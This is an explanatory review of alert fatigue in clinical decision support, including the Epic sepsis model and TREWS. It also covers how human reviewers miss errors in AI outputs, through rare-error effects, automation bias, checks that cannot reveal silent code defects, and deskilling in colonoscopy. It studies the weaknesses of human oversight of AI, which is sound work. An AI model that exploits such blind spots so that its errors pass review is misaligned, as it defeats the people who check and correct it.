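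Inappropriate overrides tend to precede more harm than appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that counted potential and definite adverse drug events after five types of alert. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for alerts about patients' kidney function, with 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. It was narrow for dose alerts, with rates of 17.6 and 11.1. In a statistical model, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Most inappropriate overrides were followed by no recorded event, so a clinician may make many of them before anything goes wrong.

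A very high override rate can include both appropriate and inappropriate overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. A check of 307 alerts found that clinicians most often made the wrong decision on drug allergy alerts, where the possible harm ranges from hives to anaphylactic shock. Duplicate-drug alerts were also very frequent at these hospitals. A single override rate for the whole system would not have shown which type of alert needed attention.

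Records of accepted alerts can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept a medication alert later prescribed the same drug. The researchers therefore counted an alert as overridden if the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for blood-thinning drugs, had the opposite problem. When an alert led a clinician to change a prescription, the record system didn't store the original order, so the researchers could not document the error the alert had prevented.

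### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the health software company Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested its first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. When it triggered an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Clinicians would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

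The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, was better received. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at five hospitals recorded an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours.

| | Epic Sepsis Model, first version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 7% | 2% |
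| Hospital encounters with an alert | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | about 25% |

TREWS had about twice the predictive value of the Epic model, even though sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. It flagged about 5% of the patients without sepsis, compared with about 17% for the Epic model. The comparison somewhat favors TREWS, because the Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, while the TREWS figures include patients whom clinicians were already treating. The two studies also defined sepsis differently.

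The alerts also fitted into clinicians' work differently from the older systems. Before TREWS, one of the hospitals used a rule-based pop-up for sepsis. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians there and heard that the pop-up kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician said it prompted clinicians for another blood test every time they opened the chart, even after they had ruled out sepsis. The hospital switched it off when TREWS was introduced.

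TREWS shows its alerts as an icon in the patient list, so clinicians can carry on with other work. A physician can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available, and nurses have their own assessment section. At clinicians' request, the developers made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before triggering an alert. This gives up some early warning, but it lets clinicians verify the alert at the bedside.

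By contrast, staff at one major health system that used the Epic model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). Acknowledging an alert is different from recording an evaluation, so the 13% and the 89% aren't directly comparable. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's success to involving nurses and doctors in its design, but cautions that training data, deployment and institutional support also differed. TREWS's developers attended staff meetings and adjusted the tool in response to complaints. A hospital that buys similar software without that support might get a weaker response from staff.

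A high evaluation rate doesn't guarantee correct decisions. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71% of the evaluated patients who had it by criteria the researchers applied later. They left up to 29% of these correct alerts unconfirmed, although some of those patients may not yet have had clear symptoms. Clinicians were also less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which suggests that alert burden still mattered.

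### AI-generated alerts in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses machine learning and can be adjusted to each hospital's data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

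Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences in predictive value between sites. Among the patients analyzed, sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, yet the predictive value was lower at Michigan (13% versus 20%). The model flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis at Michigan but only 4% at MetroHealth. A hospital therefore can't calculate its own predictive value by combining its prevalence with another site's specificity.

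Predictive value also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the sepsis model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing clinicians the results. Counting each stay once gave a predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Counting each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an average of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The lower figure is probably closer to what clinicians would experience if every high score produced an alert.

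Machine-learning alerts can improve care despite these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. But only three of the 11 studies in that review measured clinical outcomes. The other eight covered how the models were developed and how accurate they were, so they can't show how clinicians respond to the alerts.

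### Removing, muting and tailoring alerts

If uninformative alerts cause overload, removing them should help clinicians respond to the rest. In a before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, and the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that pharmacists paid more attention, because removing alerts they always override also lowers the rate. For example, if pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 of the remaining 50 and override 86%, without reading any of them more carefully. The removal still saves 50 interruptions, but to show that attention improved, the hospital would need to find that pharmacists act on more of the important alerts than before.

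The same arithmetic can make a harmless change look like fatigue. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* tracked a reminder for 19 weeks before and 19 weeks after a redesign. The reminder's appearances rose from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient, but clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per appearance fell from about 60% to 14%. A similar effect could explain some of the lower acceptance of repeated reminders in New York.

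Muting is a simpler measure, in which the software suppresses further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left their predictive value low. Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious drawback. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute made the model worse at separating higher-risk from lower-risk patients. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They think that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come just before sepsis began. Neither simulation accounted for the possibility that clinicians would take the remaining alerts more seriously.

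Tailoring keeps an alert but shows it only for patients to whom it is relevant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) summarises a study at several US academic hospitals in which clinicians made fewer inappropriate overrides with context-tailored kidney alerts than with standard ones. A drop in inappropriate overrides is more informative than a drop in the override rate because inappropriate overrides are the ones that could harm patients.

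### Indicators of alert fatigue

The number of alerts per encounter is easy to count and more informative than the total per clinician per year. Outside medicine, the equivalent for a review step is the number of flags per case. The count should cover every system that sends alerts to the same person, since the team responsible for one alert may not know about the others. It should also show how alerts vary between encounters, because an average of three could include complex cases with ten. Alruwaili and colleagues note that thresholds for alert volume depend on the setting, so a hospital learns more from changes in its own figures than from a universal limit.

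The share of repeat alerts is worth tracking separately for each type of alert. A repeat may be useful if the patient's condition has changed, but it rarely adds anything if the same clinician has already rejected the warning for a good reason. Managers should count responses per patient as well as per alert, so that they don't mistake a rise in repeats for a fall in attention.

Hospitals need to measure predictive value locally, because published values for sepsis alerts in emergency departments range from 5.8% to 54%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A hospital can run a new tool silently, as the Boston researchers did, and compare its alerts with what later happened to the patients. It should count only the alerts that clinicians would receive after any muting. It should also count the problems that triggered no alert, because a stricter threshold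 can raise predictive value but leave more cases undetected. Clinicians who rely on the tool may overlook those cases, a form of automation bias.

Fit with the recipient's role is harder to quantify. A manager can start by asking, for each type of alert, whether the recipient has the authority and information to act on it at that moment. One Australian doctor told Newton and colleagues that reminders to update a patient's resuscitation plan appeared when the doctor had opened the chart for something else. Observing the work is a useful check on such complaints. *Workload and workflow implications* (Fletcher, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 87 studies of decision support in general practice and found that most relied on clinicians' impressions of how much time it took. In a survey at a group of community children's clinics, about half of respondents said the software slowed the clinic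 down, although informal timing at one of the clinics had found no significant delays.

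## How a usually correct AI affects the reviewer's attention and judgement

Clinicians who receive mostly uninformative alerts get used to dismissing them. Reviewers of AI-written drafts, diagnoses or code often face the reverse situation, in which nearly every output is correct and should be approved. Even with enough time, they can miss errors because people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear, attention falls during long periods of monitoring, and an answer already on the screen influences the reader's judgement.

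### Rare errors are easier to miss

In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the prevalence effect. It appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

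Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

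The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less motivated, although people who know they are being tested may try harder.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible causes of the effect. When targets are rare, searchers may stop looking sooner, want more evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to targets' features. Wanting more evidence would increase misses and reduce false alarms. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%), though the difference could be due to chance. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic,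 where their d′, a measure of that ability, works out at about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. That estimate is rough because there were only 50 cancers.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem, because the same working conditions bias them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote among several students made the miss rate slightly worse. If each of three independent reviewers has a 49% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least two of them catch it is

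0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 48.5%.

A workplace could instead stop an output whenever any one reviewer objects. That catches more errors, but it also increases false rejections.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that did not remove the effect in laboratory experiments: forcing searchers to wait before answering, showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and splitting the image into two halves. Filming the searchers improved their overall performance, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards for finding rare targets helped, but had less influence than prevalence. Mixing known targets into the work does reduce misses, mainly of targets that resemble the known ones.

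None of these experiments asked people to check AI outputs, so the size of the effect in that work is uncertain. Reading a drafted letter differs from scanning for one familiar shape, and some errors in text are obvious even when they are rare. But after several hundred letters that were fine, reviewers can also stop reading sooner or need more convincing that something is wrong.

A more accurate AI can still be much safer, even if the prevalence effect applies in full. Suppose an AI produces 2,000 outputs a day and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If the reviewers behave like Wolfe's searchers, they miss 16% of 200 errors before the improvement and 30% of 20 errors after it, so missed errors fall from 32 a day to 6. That is about a fifth as many, although the AI makes only a tenth as many errors. The same amount of reviewing also stops fewer errors, 14 a day instead of 168.

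### Attention over a long session

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and pressed a key when they saw an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

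Mackworth's observers had to notice each signal at once or miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experts who screen images have a different task, since each image stays in view until they move on. Most AI outputs also stay in view. A reviewer whose attention lapses for ten seconds can reread the paragraph, whereas a safety driver in an automated car may not get another chance to notice a hazard. Mackworth's figures are therefore a better guide to live monitoring than to reviewing a queue of documents.

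Two experiments with AI show no such decline, but they were short. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 24 physicians classified each of 40 heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer. The accuracy of these initial classifications didn't change significantly between the first ten sounds and the last ten. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills checked code from an AI agent in six tasks. They corrected 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between, which probably made them more suspicious.

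Neither experiment resembles the sixth hour of a shift in which almost every AI output has been correct. Some workplaces limit the length of review sessions as a precaution. At the Chinese hospital, for example, pharmacists changed over every hour. To find out whether its own sessions are too long, an organisation will have to compare its reviewers' work early and late in a session.

### When the AI's answer comes first

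A wrong answer from an AI can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and asked them to rate on a standard scale how suspicious each mammogram looked. When the suggested rating was correct, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

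Training in how AI works doesn't reliably keep reviewers from being misled by its errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which erroneous AI advice misled physicians who had received such training. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The evidence that AI support can help is stronger in some settings, such as mammogram reading. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with the same specificity. An AI's answer can improve decisions overall while making people worse at the cases where it is wrong.

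Some reviewers would make the same mistake without the AI, so measuring how much a wrong suggestion sways them requires comparing their judgements with and without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made that comparison in 260 consultations between 13 family physicians and a voice-based AI playing the patient. A separate AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in about half. When the main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't (both figures adjusted for differences between physicians and cases).

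Only the gap of 17 percentage points could be due to seeing the suggestion, and with so few physicians it could also be chance (P = 0.09). The 39% still matters to a deployer, because cases that mislead the AI may also mislead the reviewer. Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. At least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided physicians had no reference works or other tools.

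A reviewer can doubt an output and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians a series of short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones, although the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

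*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar gap among experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was correct (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). A review step that records only the final decision would miss much of these experts' doubt.

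### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer shifts the reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to hide the answer until the reviewer has given an opinion. This is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people must think before accepting the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply adding explanations, although people liked the most effective designs least.

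Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. Its accuracy actually dropped from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

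Participants' final answers were correct 81% of the time in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. They overrode many of the AI's wrong answers, but once the AI had deteriorated they did worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Participants who did so were correct 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since the AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, every switch to its answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

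After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the repeated disagreements made them doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

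That reaction is reasonable for someone who believes the advertised accuracy. Let h be the physician's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the AI is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If a physician is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements, so the physician should usually defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and deferring is usually a mistake. Physicians could tell which situation they are in from current figures on the AI's accuracy, but not from answering before they see the AI's answer. The hospital or the developer is better placed to collect those figures than a physician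 who sees one case at a time.

The trial doesn't rule out that cognitive forcing could help in other settings. The AI deteriorated unusually fast, and all participants went through the stages in the same order. Physicians who reconsidered an answer could only replay the same recording, as they could not examine a patient or look up a history. A reviewer who can look for new evidence after a disagreement has more to gain from forming a view first.

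### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked what reviewers of a coding agent's work did between receiving a wrong output and approving it. They gave each participant two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it had a defect that made an automated check fail, and two in which it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They readily identified the faulty code when the check failed, but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

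They hadn't simply skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
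| Participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects in other ways. Far more defects were missed when participants had to decide what to check than at any other stage. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Neither the provided example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Many participants ran generic tests or asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like review in a log but may never test the faulty code.

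Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into correcting the defect rather than looking for it. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

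Catch rates were similar in other experiments. In one cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical recommendations (Choudhury and colleagues) | 52% | 50% | 16% |
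| Ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | about 25% | 44% noticed | 10% |
| Code with silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects | not reported |
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 100% | 58% | none to reject |

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces that would consider an AI ready for use. If the prevalence effect carries over to AI outputs, reviewers who see one error in a hundred outputs will catch a smaller share of similar errors than the participants did. On the other hand, workplace reviewers may know the material better, have more at stake and face errors that are easier to spot. Deployers can't take a catch rate directly from these experiments, but the results make it hard to justify assuming a rate of 90% or more without a local test.

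### Learning that the AI is wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that reviewers become more careful after seeing the AI fail, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants performed about the same overall before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, one correct output may be enough to restore the reviewer's trust.

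Learning is even harder when the AI's advice determines what the reviewer sees. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to 60 fictional patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome straight away.

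The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" to the drug and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. Because they treated nearly every patient in the first group, they saw many recoveries there and had few untreated patients for comparison. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians generally failed to notice. A lender has a similar problem if its staff reject nearly every applicant whom an AI marks as risky, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

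Reminding reviewers in general terms that the AI can be wrong may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which such warnings made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But a reviewer who already expects some errors still has to work out which outputs contain them.

### Explanations and signs of uncertainty

Explanations of the AI's reasoning could direct reviewers to the outputs that deserve doubt, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* similarly warns about heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the AI, because a plausible heatmap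 doesn't establish that the AI reasoned correctly.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. They conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If so, a link to the exact sentence in a contract should help a reviewer more than a paragraph on why the AI's summary is sound, because the reviewer can compare the sentence with the summary in seconds.

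Displays of uncertainty also work only if they help people tell wrong answers from correct ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty rating for the AI's whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. With ratings for the relations within an answer, people clicked on a source link for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of correct ones. With word-by-word ratings or no ratings, people did not check wrong answers significantly more often than correct ones. Even with the useful displays, people left many wrong answers unchecked, and they would get no warning if the AI was confident in a wrong answer.

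### Reviewers who depart from wrong advice

Some reviewers do notice when an AI goes wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation, aided by a risk score that a tool calculates from county records. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners departed from the tool's recommendation more often when the score was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

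Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score that was too low could conflict with what they already knew. Physicians in the heart-sound trial had only one recording and a brief description of the patient. The screeners also used the tool in their real jobs, where they could have learned which scores were plausible. The study didn't test either factor experimentally, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that screeners caught most of the miscalculated scores, only that they treated those scores differently from correct ones.

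Other professionals make little use of AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians must have missed or rejected much of the advice it could have provided. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* says physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

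Ignoring an AI protects people from its mistakes but also discards its correct answers. A deployer needs reviewers who respond differently to correct and incorrect outputs, as the Allegheny screeners did. This ability, measured by d′, was about 1.0 for the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment and about 1.1 for the experts in *EduPanel*, compared with 2.9 for the stronger reviewer in the head-scan example. To get closer to 2.9, the clinicians would have needed better evidence or more skill at using it, not just more suspicion.

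### What to inspect in a planned review step

The expected error rate helps predict how often a reviewer will find an error. If 3% of outputs are wrong, a proper check takes four minutes and reviewers catch 80% of errors, each reviewer will find one about every 2.8 hours. If only 0.3% are wrong, that becomes 28 hours, or about a week for someone who reviews for 5.5 hours a day. This rate should be estimated separately for each serious type of error. A reviewer who corrects awkward phrasing all day may see a dangerous dosage only once a year, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice at finding one kind of target does little to help people find a very different kind.

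Session length is easy to find from a rota, but its effect depends on the work. Once review is under way, the deployer can compare corrections and time per item between the first and last hours of a session. This comparison works only if the software assigns items in random order. If reviewers take the hardest items first, they will appear to lose concentration as the session goes on.

A deployer can see on the screen whether reviewers get the AI's result before or after making their own decision, and can usually change the order. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI leads reviewers to correct 40 of their own mistakes and to abandon ten right answers. The net gain is 30 correct cases, but the record also identifies the ten that the AI made worse.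 Reviewers need more time for each item because they have to decide before seeing the AI's result, and the staffing plan needs to allow for this. Doing this for a random sample of cases may be enough.

Reviewers have access to source evidence only if they can see material that the AI did not write or select. If a reviewer compares an AI's recommendation with an AI's summary of the case file, the two may agree because both left out the same page. The deployer should check whether the original file contains anything that the AI did not use, and how often reviewers open that file.

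A manager can measure the effort it takes to show that an output is wrong by giving a skilled reviewer a few wrong outputs, pointing out the error in each, and timing how long it takes to prove it. If approval takes one click but proof takes ten minutes and a login to another system, reviewers have a strong reason to accept what looks plausible. Automated checks reduce this effort for the errors they cover, but a pass can also discourage people from looking for other errors. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should make clear what a passed check establishes and highlight untested requirements, though they have not yet tried this out.

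## Staffing, skill and training of reviewers

Easy access to the evidence helps only if the reviewer can judge it. A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the AI and to know how this AI tends to fail. An excellent radiologist may not know where to look for errors if they have never seen the scan-reading tool make one, and knowing the tool's error statistics doesn't enable an engineer to read a scan. The workplace also needs enough qualified people on duty whenever outputs arrive, including when someone is ill or on holiday.

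The ability to work unaided can be hard to keep, because the AI takes over much of the practice that maintains it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same irony applies to AI agents. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer notice that something important is missing.

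### Detection before and after AI in colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Because the centres then used the software only on some days, the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This drop of six percentage points (95%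 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Over the same period, Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this extra work could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the later patients who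 had an unaided examination were chosen at random.

The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a decline might appear first in the small ones. The detection rate on days when the AI was running is also some evidence against skill loss. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. Skill could have fallen so far that the AI did not make up for it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection, whether or not the AI was running.

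A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

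| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, equivalent to a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

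The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after the AI is gone. If so, it may come more from habits of attention than from lost knowledge, and it would matter most where people switch between aided and unaided work.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, though here too growing experience could have masked a loss. In a review published in October 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. Deployers therefore have reason to monitor unaided skill, but they cannot reliably predict how fast it will fall.

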